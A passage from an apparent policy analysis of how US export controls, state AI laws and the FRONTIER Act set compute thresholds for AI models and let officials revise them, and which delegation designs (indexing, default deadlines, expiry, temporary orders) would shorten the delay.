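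The bureau closed this gap on October 17, 2023, just over a year after the first rule. It dropped the condition about connections, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself. It also added a test of processing power per square millimetre, to stop companies from splitting one powerful chip into several small ones. The new rule was due to take effect in mid-November, but within a week the government told Nvidia to stop unlicensed shipments of several chips immediately.

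Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just below a secondary threshold of 2,400. It was much weaker than the H100 at processing but had faster memory, which helps a model answer questions quickly. The rule did not count memory speed. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around the limits, she would control it the next day. But the H20 went on sale in 2024, and the government did not require a licence for it until April 2025.

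Even without notice and comment, the bureau needed about a year to respond to each redesign, while Nvidia took about a month to offer the first one. Officials freed from a legal procedure still need time to notice a problem, agree on a solution across several departments and consult allies.

The choice of measure also caused problems. The 2006 supercomputer formula had excluded low-precision arithmetic because counting it exaggerated the scientific value of cheap chips. AI developers use that arithmetic for most of their training, so the bureau had to count it again in 2022. The bureau had to drop connection speed as a condition in 2023 and consider memory speed in 2025.

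### The AI Diffusion Rule

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the bureau released its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which extended chip licensing to most of the world and set quotas for many countries. The rule also introduced the first export control on model weights, the numerical parameters needed to run or copy a trained model. A company would have needed a licence to send most countries the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 FLOP or more.

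The rule exempted models with published weights, along with closed models less powerful than the best published one. The control would have loosened as open models improved, without any revision of the 10^26 figure. The exemption automatically applied the administration's old argument about available computers, and it had the same weakness, since a closed model could become exempt because an equally dangerous one was already public.

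The bureau issued the rule in final form and invited comments afterwards. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it. On May 13 the Commerce Department, now under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, so the 10^26 threshold for model weights never bound any developer. The department said that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

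The same bureau had proposed a 10^26 reporting rule through notice and comment in September 2024, and that effort also ended with the change of president. The faster procedure put a rule into force before the inauguration, but the new administration dropped it four months later.

An ordinary rule would have been harder to discard, because the department would normally have needed notice and comment to repeal it. The procedures that delay a new threshold also protect it from quick repeal, which benefits developers who spend money on compliance. But being able to discard a rule quickly is useful if the rule was a mistake, as many American allies thought this one was.

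### Chip policy since May 2025

Policy on China then changed direction several times. In July 2025, three months after blocking the H20, the government told Nvidia it would license sales again, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip, in return for a 25% share.

A January 2026 rule put this into effect. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications for chips that score below 21,000 and have total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 scores about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's score.

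Technical progress cannot account for a shift of that size in nine months. Even with progress of 5× a year, a threshold would have moved by only a factor of 3.3. The administration had changed its view of the controls' purpose and decided that it was worth selling China some good chips to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. An agency that is exempt from procedural requirements can follow the technology closely, but it can also change the rules within weeks whenever political opinion changes.

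At least one change has tightened the controls rather than relaxed them. *Moolenaar* (2026), a June 2 statement from the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomes an administration decision to block sales of controlled chips to Chinese companies outside mainland China.

### A threshold reset every year

Some members of Congress want to replace this discretion with a formula. In a letter to the Commerce Department in August 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed a "rolling technical threshold" based on the best chip China can make for itself. On April 15, 2026, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, introduced a bill based on the idea, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act. As of June, AIP's entry for the bill, *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026), showed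 no cosponsors or further action.

Under a draft dated the day before, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to publish measures of chip performance, including processing power, connection speed and memory speed. Within a year of enactment, and at least once a year after that, it would assess China's chip industry and set an export limit. The limit could not exceed 110% of the performance of China's best chip. A chip would count only if its manufacturer made enough to meet a quarter of demand from the countries the bill targets, so a few prototypes would not raise the limit.

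If processing power were the only criterion, China would have to mass-produce a chip scoring about 14,400 before the department could license the H200. If no Chinese chip met the production test, the department would have to refuse all applications. Under a separate provision, the department would refuse applications by default once those countries' total stock of AI hardware reached 5% of the American stock.

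This formula is easier to update than a compute threshold for dangerous models, because officials can examine a Chinese chip and estimate how many a factory makes. It also specifies in advance what the threshold should track. But the department could lower the limit only by telling Congress in writing that a specific security threat required it, so one overestimate of Chinese production could keep the limit too high for years.

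The bill is much less flexible about what the limit measures. The department could not add, change or remove a measure until 24 months after its first assessment, which would be almost three years after enactment if it used all the time allowed. By comparison, Nvidia needed about a month to exploit a poorly chosen measure in 2022. Even after the 24 months, either of two congressional committees could block a change or removal by objecting in writing within 90 days. That provision might not survive in court, since the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overrule the executive without passing a law.

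## How far do American AI laws and bills let their thresholds move?

American AI laws and bills give officials little power to change a compute threshold. A California agency can recommend a new number to the legislature, but no agency in New York or Illinois can change the number in its state's law. The federal FRONTIER Act would let an official raise the threshold but not lower it. President Biden's executive order and California's SB 1047 were more flexible, but President Trump revoked the order and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

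### Two flexible designs that did not last

Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and to update them "as needed on a regular basis". The department could have raised or lowered the order's placeholder of 10^26 operations, or replaced compute with another measure. It could also have changed the separate placeholder of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

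But "as needed" left the timing to the department, much as "when necessary" leaves it to the European Commission. The order's general definition also covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters, so a distilled model with three billion might not have been covered, whatever conditions the department chose.

California's SB 1047 originally had a test designed to adjust as algorithms improved. The version the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much.

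After critics complained that the bill would stifle innovation, the Assembly removed this test. Under the final version, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute threshold from January 1, 2027, and 10^26 would have applied until it did. To be covered, a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that these changes shifted the bill from guarding against underinclusion to guarding against overinclusion. The performance test had added capable models that used little compute, whereas the cost floor removed models that used a lot of compute but were cheap to train.

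The $100 million floor would also have made the agency's power lopsided, because lowering the compute figure could not have brought in any model that cost less. Suppose that a chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second costs $2 an hour to rent. Then $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. If chip performance per dollar kept improving by 1.5× a year, the same money would buy about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP after four years. The floor would have raised the effective threshold without any decision by the agency, and only the legislature could have stopped the increase.

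### What the three state laws allow

Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must review the law's main definitions every year and recommend any changes to the legislature. Its first review is due by January 1, 2027. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. It must also follow any definition in federal law as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.

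The department can recommend any change, including a lower threshold or a capability test, but it cannot enact its recommendations. Most California statutes take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them, so a recommendation made in January 2027 would normally bind developers no earlier than January 2028. If the right threshold changed by 3× to 4× a year, the new number would be off by that factor when it took effect. The legislature could ignore the recommendation, or it could act faster by passing an urgency bill, which needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

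The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) advised California's expert working group on how to keep such definitions current. Its suggestions included periodic reviews and a designated updater with the necessary information and expertise. SB 53 requires periodic reviews, but the expert it designates can only give advice.

New York and Illinois also wrote 10^26 into their statutes without giving an agency the power to change it, so changing it takes another bill. An amending bill can pass quickly. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it the following March, before any developer had to comply. But she and legislative leaders had agreed on those amendments as part of the deal to sign the original law, and the amendments left 10^26 in place. In Illinois, a bill that passes after May 31 cannot take effect until June of the next year unless three-fifths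 of each house agrees.

Three legislatures would have to make the same change to keep the state laws aligned. If only California lowered its threshold to 10^25 operations, a developer with a model trained using 5 × 10^25 operations would have duties there but not in New York or Illinois.

| Measure | Who can change the compute figure | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Commerce Department | Up, down or to another measure | Regularly, "as needed" |
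| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | Government Operations Agency | Up or down, above a $100 million cost floor | From 2027 |
| SB 53 | Legislature, with yearly advice from an agency | Any | By new statute |
| RAISE Act and Illinois law | Legislature | Any | By new statute |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only | Review at least every two years, then rulemaking and a 180-day wait |

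### Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4, 2026. The draft's three-year bar on state laws about AI development, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), drew the most resistance.

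The July bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whose powers include a limited one over the bill's thresholds. Under section 3(f), the Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The same power covers the financial thresholds that decide which developers have heavier duties:

- A **frontier developer** has trained a model above the compute threshold, or started to. It must publish a report on each new frontier model and notify the Under Secretary of serious safety incidents.
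- A **large frontier developer** has also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years. It must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.
- A **very large frontier developer** has passed $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period, and must hire a licensed verifier.

Under the bill, the Under Secretary should set each threshold to cover only the models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk." The Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithms and hardware, the cost of developing models, inflation, and the effect on the companies concerned.

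These criteria fit poorly with a power only to raise the threshold. They tie the threshold to danger, so efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, but the Under Secretary could use them only as a reason not to raise it. If models trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP began to pose a catastrophic risk, the Under Secretary could not set the threshold low enough to cover them.

The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least once every two years, decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons online. But the bill requires a yearly review of the rules on what developers' safety frameworks must contain. These schedules imply that the content of the duties will go out of date faster than the definition of who owes them, even though that definition depends on a number that might change by 3× or more a year.

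An increase in the threshold takes effect at least 180 days after the Under Secretary publishes the final rule, and applies only to obligations that arise from then on. A developer could therefore still be penalized for an earlier violation, even if the higher threshold now exempts it.

The 180-day wait is hard to explain. Laws usually delay a new rule so that people can prepare to comply, but raising these thresholds only removes duties, so the wait mostly keeps companies under rules that the government has already decided they don't need. It would make more sense if the Under Secretary could also lower the thresholds.

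### How long an increase would take

The bill requires the Under Secretary to follow 5 U.S.C. 553, the ordinary notice-and-comment procedure. Suppose Congress passes the bill and the threshold needs to rise on January 1, 2028. If the Under Secretary started at once and finished in a year, which would be quick for a contested rule, the final rule would come out at the start of 2029. Developers could not rely on the higher threshold until the end of June 2029, 18 months after it was needed.

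The Under Secretary could act between reviews but wouldn't have to. If the need arose just after a review and the office waited two years for the next one, the new threshold would not apply until mid-2031.

The earlier drift formula, error = g^L, shows how far off a number chosen at the outset would be. Here g is growth in the largest training runs, since that growth is the main reason to raise a threshold.

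| What happens | Delay | Error at 4× a year | Error at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work starts at once and takes a year | 1.5 years | 8× | 11× |
| Work starts at once and takes two and a half years | 3 years | 64× | 125× |
| The office waits for the next review, then takes a year | 3.5 years | 128× | 280× |

The 180-day wait alone is long enough for the right threshold to double. The Under Secretary could reduce the error by choosing a threshold to suit the date the rule takes effect, but this would require a forecast that developers and safety groups could challenge in their comments.

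Section 553's good cause exception might let the Under Secretary skip public comment in unusual circumstances, but the 180-day wait would still apply because the bill imposes it separately. It is also hard to imagine an emergency that would require the government to regulate fewer AI models immediately.

Recent evidence suggests that training runs may no longer be growing as fast, which would make these errors smaller. The Under Secretary would then have less need to raise the threshold, but the case for a power to lower it would be just as strong.

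### What an increase can and cannot fix

Raising the threshold can fix overinclusion. Epoch AI's median projection is that 235 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030. If most of them turned out to be unremarkable, the Under Secretary could raise the threshold to 10^27, which would exempt over half of them if the projection held. Until then, the burden of overinclusion would be fairly light, because a small company above 10^26 would owe only the lightest duties.

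It cannot fix underinclusion, which grows as better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less than 10^26 FLOP. The law would not cover such a model, whatever the size of the company. Even a very large developer's safety framework would have to cover only its frontier models, so Anthropic's would not have to cover the many 2026 Claude models it trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. The bill's emergency orders also apply only to frontier models.

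A mistaken increase might be permanent. Suppose the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 based on poor public data, then learned that dangerous models needed only 3 × 10^26. An agency can normally repeal its own rule, which would bring back the statutory 10^26. But a developer could argue that repealing an increase is a decrease, which the bill doesn't authorise, and after *Loper Bright* a judge would decide without deferring to the agency. An Under Secretary who knew this might reasonably hesitate to raise the threshold at all.

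There are respectable reasons to limit the power this way. Developers would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the reporting or verification rules, and up to $10 million for breaking an emergency order. Some legislators will think that only Congress should expose new companies to such penalties. An official who can only narrow the law's coverage is also unlikely to lose a major questions case. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority "narrow", which may help win votes from members who distrust agencies.

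The restriction matters more because the bill would also limit the states. According to the summary, states could not impose new transparency, auditing or incident-reporting obligations on AI developers for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the provision's targets. California's Department of Technology might still recommend a lower threshold, but the legislature might no longer be able to adopt it. A state could argue that models below 10^26 are not "frontier AI", so states can still regulate them. If that argument failed, only Congress could extend these duties to smaller models.

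### Drafting errors and the bill's prospects

A working copy of the bill from the U.S. House of Representatives, stamped July 22, 2026, prints the compute threshold as "10✖26". Read literally, that is 260 operations, which every AI model exceeds. The sponsors' summary gives 10^26, so the exponent was evidently lost in typesetting.

Section 3(f) also refers to "subsection (l) of section 2", but section 2 numbers its definitions from 1 to 22 and has no lettered subsections. The letters match the numbers in alphabetical order, so (l) corresponds to the twelfth definition, "frontier model", and (k), (o) and (v) correspond to the three kinds of developer. The drafters seem to have changed the numbering without updating the references.

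Another reference may be wrong. The Under Secretary must consider how a change would affect companies subject to sections 5 and 6, which cover independent verification and how duties accumulate across the tiers. But a higher compute threshold would mainly affect companies that owe the basic reporting duties in section 4, so the drafters may have meant sections 4 and 5.

Courts can correct an obvious clerical mistake when the intended meaning is clear, and a threshold of 260 operations is absurd enough to qualify. The Under Secretary could also raise 260 to 10^26 by regulation, though that would take about 18 months. Congress could fix all of these errors much more easily in committee.

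It has little time to do so. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the bill since its referral to two House committees on July 23. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then dies. If this one does, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, and could then correct the text and reconsider section 3(f).

### The dispute over 10^25

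Anthropic has moved towards a lower threshold over the past year. When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it accepted 10^26 as a starting point but warned that this threshold might not cover some powerful models. In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, it recommended 10^25 (Anthropic, 2026). It also said that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall over time, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make sense.

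The framework combines the lower figure with a financial test. It would cover only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year, but the framework does not specify whether the agency could change them itself.

On October 16, *Politico* published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks responded on X with a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

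Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, the day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay asking Congress for legislation including independent testing and limits on the pace of development. According to EconoTimes, Sacks argued that large laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, so a low threshold would favor established companies.

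He has a point about the compute figure taken alone. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 1.5× a year, the cost will fall to about $3 million in four years. A fixed threshold of 10^25 would then cover companies that nobody would call frontier developers.

The financial test resolves much of this objection if the draft bill includes it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, describing the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. A startup that spent $20 million a year on AI could train above 10^25 without any obligations under the framework. Its spending would have to grow 3.5× a year for about three years to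 reach $1 billion, and by then it would no longer be a small company.

In some cases the framework exempts small developers that the FRONTIER Act would cover. The FRONTIER Act would treat a company as a large frontier developer if it had trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and had $60 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in AI spending over three years. The framework would not cover that company unless most of the spending fell in a single year. But the framework would cover a company with $600 million in yearly AI revenue and a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, while the FRONTIER Act would not.

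Anthropic argues for the lower threshold by pointing to what models below 10^26 can already do. Sam McCandlish's disclosure about the 2026 Claude models strengthened that argument. A law meant to cover dangerous models has to work for the most efficient developer as well as the one that uses the most compute, so the Claude figures are more relevant here than Sacks's figure of 10^27 for leading models.

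Safety advocates disliked the leaked draft for different reasons. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls it "remarkably rigid" because it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Since the draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Lowering the compute threshold would bring more models under the law but would not let officials change what their developers must do.

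According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic has promised to rewrite the draft's language on state laws, which it told lawmakers was "not precise enough". Cimino also said it was probably time to reconsider the draft's risk thresholds. He meant the casualty and damage levels that count as a catastrophe, which the draft took from California law, not the 10^25 FLOP compute threshold.

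The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 would matter less if an official could correct it in either direction. Because the Under Secretary could only raise the threshold, a starting number that is too high would be much harder to correct than one that is too low. If Sacks proved right, the Under Secretary could raise a 10^25 threshold to 10^26 in about 18 months, but if Anthropic proved right, Congress would have to pass another law to lower a 10^26 threshold.

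That is a good argument for starting low, but it depends on the official using the power. The European Commission has had a similar opportunity to raise its own threshold of 10^25, and several governments have urged it to, but it has not done so. Smaller companies have some reason to doubt that an American official would be quicker to raise one.

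## Which delegation designs shorten the delay, and at what cost?

Lawmakers can shorten the revision lag by writing a formula that changes the threshold automatically, setting the agency a strict timetable, letting it act on one model at a time, or giving private experts a role. These designs differ in how long the lag is, whether the threshold can move both up and down, whether the design would survive in court, who answers for mistakes, and how easily a developer could game it. No design does well on all five.

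### Numbers that update themselves

American merger law has indexed its size thresholds to gross national product for two decades. Companies must notify the government before large mergers, and in 2000 Congress told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to adjust the thresholds for notification every year. The main threshold started at $50 million and rose from $126.4 million in 2025 to $133.9 million in 2026, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Revises Hart-Scott-Rodino Thresholds for 2026* (2026).

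The FTC announced the 2026 figures on January 14 and published them two days later in a two-page notice, *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026). They applied to deals that closed on or after February 17, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Announces Revised Thresholds for HSR Filings and Interlocking Directorates* (2026), so the whole process took about five weeks. The FTC did not ask for comments, because it had only done the arithmetic that Congress prescribed. The threshold can also fall, as it did in 2010 and 2021 after the economy shrank. The most serious interruption seems to have been a government shutdown that delayed one year's announcement, which JD Supra's *Federal Trade Commission Announces Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds* mentions.

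This index is easy to run. The 2026 increase was only 6%, so a late or slightly wrong adjustment does little harm. The government already calculates gross national product for other purposes, and no merging company can influence it.

The right compute threshold may change by 3× or more a year, and no official statistic measures algorithmic progress or the size of training runs. Congress could write an assumed rate of change into the statute. Nobody could manipulate that rate, but it might be wrong. Congress could instead tell an agency to measure the rate each year, which would be more accurate but would depend on data that developers mostly keep secret.

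### One indexed threshold over three years

Suppose Congress sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for January 2027 and wants the law to keep covering any model as capable as one trained with that much compute in 2027. It assumes that training efficiency improves 3× a year, so the statute divides the threshold by three each January. The threshold falls to 3.3 × 10^25 in 2028, 1.1 × 10^25 in 2029 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2030.

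If a is the assumed rate and g is the true one, then after n years

error = (g / a)^n

The table applies this formula to several of the published estimates of efficiency gains.

| True yearly gain in efficiency | Right threshold in 2030 | A fixed 10^26 would be | The indexed threshold would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 2.4 × 10^25 | 4× too high | 7× too low |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10^24 | 27× too high | Correct |
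| 6× | 4.6 × 10^23 | 216× too high | 8× too high |
| 10× | 10^23 | 1,000× too high | 37× too high |

The index is much more accurate than the fixed number in most of these cases, even when the assumed rate is badly wrong. It is less accurate only if the true rate is below the square root of the assumed rate, about 1.7× here, and Gundlach's estimate of 1.6× is just below that. A more cautious assumption of 2× a year would be more accurate than a fixed number at any true rate above 1.4×, but it would leave the threshold 27× too high if the true rate were 6×. This comparison assumes that a threshold that is too low is no worse than one that is too high by the same factor, and many developers would disagree.

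An index that raises the threshold is riskier than one that lowers it. Suppose Congress wanted to cover only the largest models and raised the threshold 5× a year, to 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP by 2030. If the largest run in early 2027 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and runs then grew only 2× a year, the largest run in 2030 would take 4 × 10^27 FLOP, and the law would cover nobody. Developers would have no reason to object, though they would soon complain about a threshold that fell too fast.

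Congress could limit the harm from errors in the index by letting an agency correct it every year or two. The agency would then have to choose among conflicting estimates, so it would probably need to take comments and could face a lawsuit over its reasoning. The index would keep adjusting the threshold in the meantime, so a slow correction would do less harm than a slow revision of a fixed number.

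If a statute sets the rate at which a threshold changes, the threshold is about as safe from legal challenge as it can be, because no agency has discretion over it. Legislators are clearly responsible for the rate, but voters and journalists are less likely to notice a threshold that changes automatically than one that changes after a public decision.

### Definitions relative to the most advanced models

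A definition can also refer to the best models at the time, as the EU does in its definition of high-impact capabilities. An American statute might cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run in the past two years. The threshold would rise as soon as someone trained a larger model, and it could fall if training runs shrank.

A threshold that depends on competitors' compute would leave developers uncertain whether the law covered their models, because companies rarely disclose how much compute they have used. An official could collect the figures in confidence and publish the resulting threshold, but this would bring back some delay.

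One very large run could also change other developers' duties. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest run, and that run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If one company then trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^27 and exempt existing models between the old and new thresholds, although they would be just as capable as before. A relative definition therefore suits a law about the few leading models better than a law about a fixed level of danger.

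The Center for Data Innovation proposes a definition based on capabilities instead of compute. It wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, to develop the definition in consultation with the private sector and create a process for updating it regularly. CAISI has relevant expertise, and a definition based on dangerous capabilities could cover distilled and reasoning models that a compute threshold misses.

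The proposal would also limit the category to relatively few models, which could conflict with its focus on capabilities if many models became dangerous. Congress would have to decide whether CAISI's definition was binding. If it was, changing it would normally require notice and comment, which would bring back the revision delay.

Capability definitions can also give a company reason not to test its models for dangerous abilities, because finding one could bring it under the law, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Mandatory testing by outsiders would reduce this problem, but the law would first have to identify which companies must be tested.

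### Deadlines with defaults

Legislators often give agencies deadlines, but agencies often miss them. Someone then has to sue to enforce the deadline, and if they win, the court usually sets a new one. A statute can avoid the need for a lawsuit by specifying a default outcome that takes effect if the agency is late.

California's SB 1047 included a mild default, a threshold of 10^26 operations that would have applied until a state agency set its own. The default would have prevented a gap in the law, but anyone who preferred it would have benefited from agency delay.

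Congress chose a harsher default for hazardous waste in 1984. It told the EPA to set treatment standards for hundreds of wastes by May 1990, and banned land disposal of any waste that had no standard by then. Companies that might otherwise have welcomed delay now needed the agency to finish, and it issued the last large group of standards by the deadline. A 1990 law on nutrition labels instead made the Food and Drug Administration's proposed rules final automatically if the agency did not finish its rules on time.

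The default that applies when an agency misses its deadline for revising a compute threshold should put pressure on whoever is best able to cause delay. Developers have most of the relevant data and can pay for long comments and lawsuits. If the threshold fell by a factor of three whenever the agency missed its yearly deadline, developers who opposed a lower threshold would have reason to help the agency finish. People who wanted a lower threshold would then gain from delay, but they generally have less money to spend on causing it.

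Courts should accept a default that Congress writes, since a developer cannot challenge a statute for being poorly explained. The default also makes the agency more accountable, because if the agency fails to act, there is a visible result on a known date.

The FRONTIER Act has deadlines but no such defaults. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, three sets of regulations would be due within 180 days of enactment: minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for licensing verifiers, and criteria for deciding when a developer has substantially changed a model or framework. The bill assigns this work to an office that does not yet exist. Two White House reviews of average length and a one-month comment period would take up nearly all of the 180 days, leaving little time for drafting.

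Late regulations would delay some of the bill's duties but not others. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework within about a year of enactment, even if the minimum requirements were late. But the largest developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to do the work. If the regulations were on time and the first licence took another six months, verification would begin two years after enactment. If the regulations took two years and the licence again took six months, verification would begin after three and a half years.

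### Shorter comments or a yearly calendar

Shortening the comment period saves little time. For a threshold that changes by a factor of three each year, cutting the period from 60 days to 30 would reduce the drift by only about 10%. It would also give outside researchers less time to check the agency's estimates, while large developers could assign more staff to the task.

A fixed yearly calendar would probably shorten the delay more. The agency that runs Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, revises its hospital payment rates on such a calendar. It usually proposes new rates in April, takes comments for 60 days, publishes the final rates around the start of August and applies them on October 1. The rules are hundreds of pages long and affect far more money than a compute threshold would. The agency can keep to the schedule because it knows the dates in advance,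 it reuses most of its method, and a statute protects some of its calculations from lawsuits.

An AI agency could set its method for estimating algorithmic progress in one full rulemaking, then use that method to update the threshold every year through a six-month process. If algorithmic progress is 3× a year, a threshold would drift by a factor of 1.7 in six months, compared with 9 in two years. The agency could still miss its deadlines, and a developer could challenge each year's number, but courts are fairly tolerant of numbers that an agency reaches by a consistent and well-explained method.

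The schedule would matter most if a new way of training models made the old method useless, but it would also be hardest to keep then, because the agency would need another full rulemaking.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces legislators or officials to reconsider a rule, because the rule ends unless they renew it. According to Roll Call, the federal discussion draft of June 2026 puts a three-year limit on its bar on state laws. The compute threshold could similarly expire every two years.

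An expiry date is a deadline for renewing a threshold, which lapses if the deadline is missed. If the statute had no other definition, no model would then be covered, so developers would only have to block the renewal. If the statute switched to a lower threshold instead, people who wanted broader coverage would have the advantage.

Expiry also doesn't guarantee a review. After the main export control statute lapsed in 1994, Congress took until 2018 to replace it with a permanent one. Lawmakers may instead renew a provision at the last minute without examining it. An expiry date is most useful when it applies only to the numerical threshold and a sensible replacement, such as an index, takes over automatically.

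A short expiry period can also make companies less willing to invest in compliance. A developer would hesitate to build a testing program for duties that might disappear in a year.

### Temporary scheduling of drugs

Drug law has a pacing problem much like the one in AI. The Controlled Substances Act sorts dangerous drugs into five schedules, and adding a drug to one normally requires a scientific evaluation and a formal procedure. In the early 1980s, this typically took 6 to 12 months. Chemists used that time to sell new drugs that differed slightly from banned ones and were therefore legal.

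In 1984 Congress gave the Attorney General a faster way to restrict a drug, by temporarily placing it in Schedule I, the strictest category, to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety". The Attorney General has delegated this power to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which must publish a notice and wait at least 30 days before issuing the order. The order now lasts two years, and the DEA can extend it for another year while it works on a permanent rule.

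The Supreme Court upheld this power in *Touby v. United States* (1991). The DEA had temporarily banned a stimulant known as Euphoria, and two defendants convicted of making it argued that Congress had delegated too much power. The Court unanimously disagreed, because the statute allowed a temporary ban only to avoid an imminent hazard and listed what the Attorney General had to consider. The statute barred direct challenges to a temporary order, but defendants could still challenge it in a criminal trial.

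A similar power would let an AI official apply the duties for frontier models to a named model after 30 days' notice, even if training it took less than 10^26 FLOP. The appropriate threshold would change by only about 10% during those 30 days. The order would expire unless the agency justified a permanent rule. The European Commission can already designate individual models, but its designations do not expire automatically.

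Temporary measures often last longer than planned. In February 2018 the DEA used its power to ban a family of drugs related to fentanyl, defined by chemical structure. The ban was due to last two years, but Congress extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in July 2025. For more than seven years, people faced severe penalties over substances that the government had never evaluated individually. But the alternative was to ban each new variant after it had reached users.

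Developers could respond to temporary orders as drug makers did, by releasing a slightly different product. An order that named only one model would miss a successor released the following month, so orders would also have to cover modified versions and copies.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an order stopping or restricting the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order would take effect when the developer received it. The House text sets out a procedure with two kinds of order.

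The Secretary would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Before that order, the developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could then ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to hold the hearing and reach a decision within 30 days of the request. The Secretary would have the burden of justifying the order, though an official the Secretary chose could run the hearing.

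A provisional order would last 45 days at most. To continue the restrictions, the Secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order before the provisional one ended. The final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, making a new finding for each renewal.

Under this timetable, if the developer requested a hearing on day ten and the Secretary decided on day 40, the Secretary would have only five days left to issue a final order. If the decision came after day 45, the restrictions would already have ended. The Secretary could not then issue a final order, which requires a provisional order to be in force, or another provisional order on the same facts. A developer might therefore gain from complicating the hearing as much as possible.

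Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A developer could challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could overturn it if the Secretary had acted unreasonably or unlawfully. Filing a challenge would not automatically suspend the order. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days of each order. Anyone who deliberately violated an order could face up to ten years in prison.

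The orders would deal with distillation better than the bill's threshold does. Unless it specified otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and any model later trained in substantial part on the original's outputs or weights, even if the new model did not exceed 10^26 FLOP. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them, so an unrelated company that had already distilled the model could keep using its copy.

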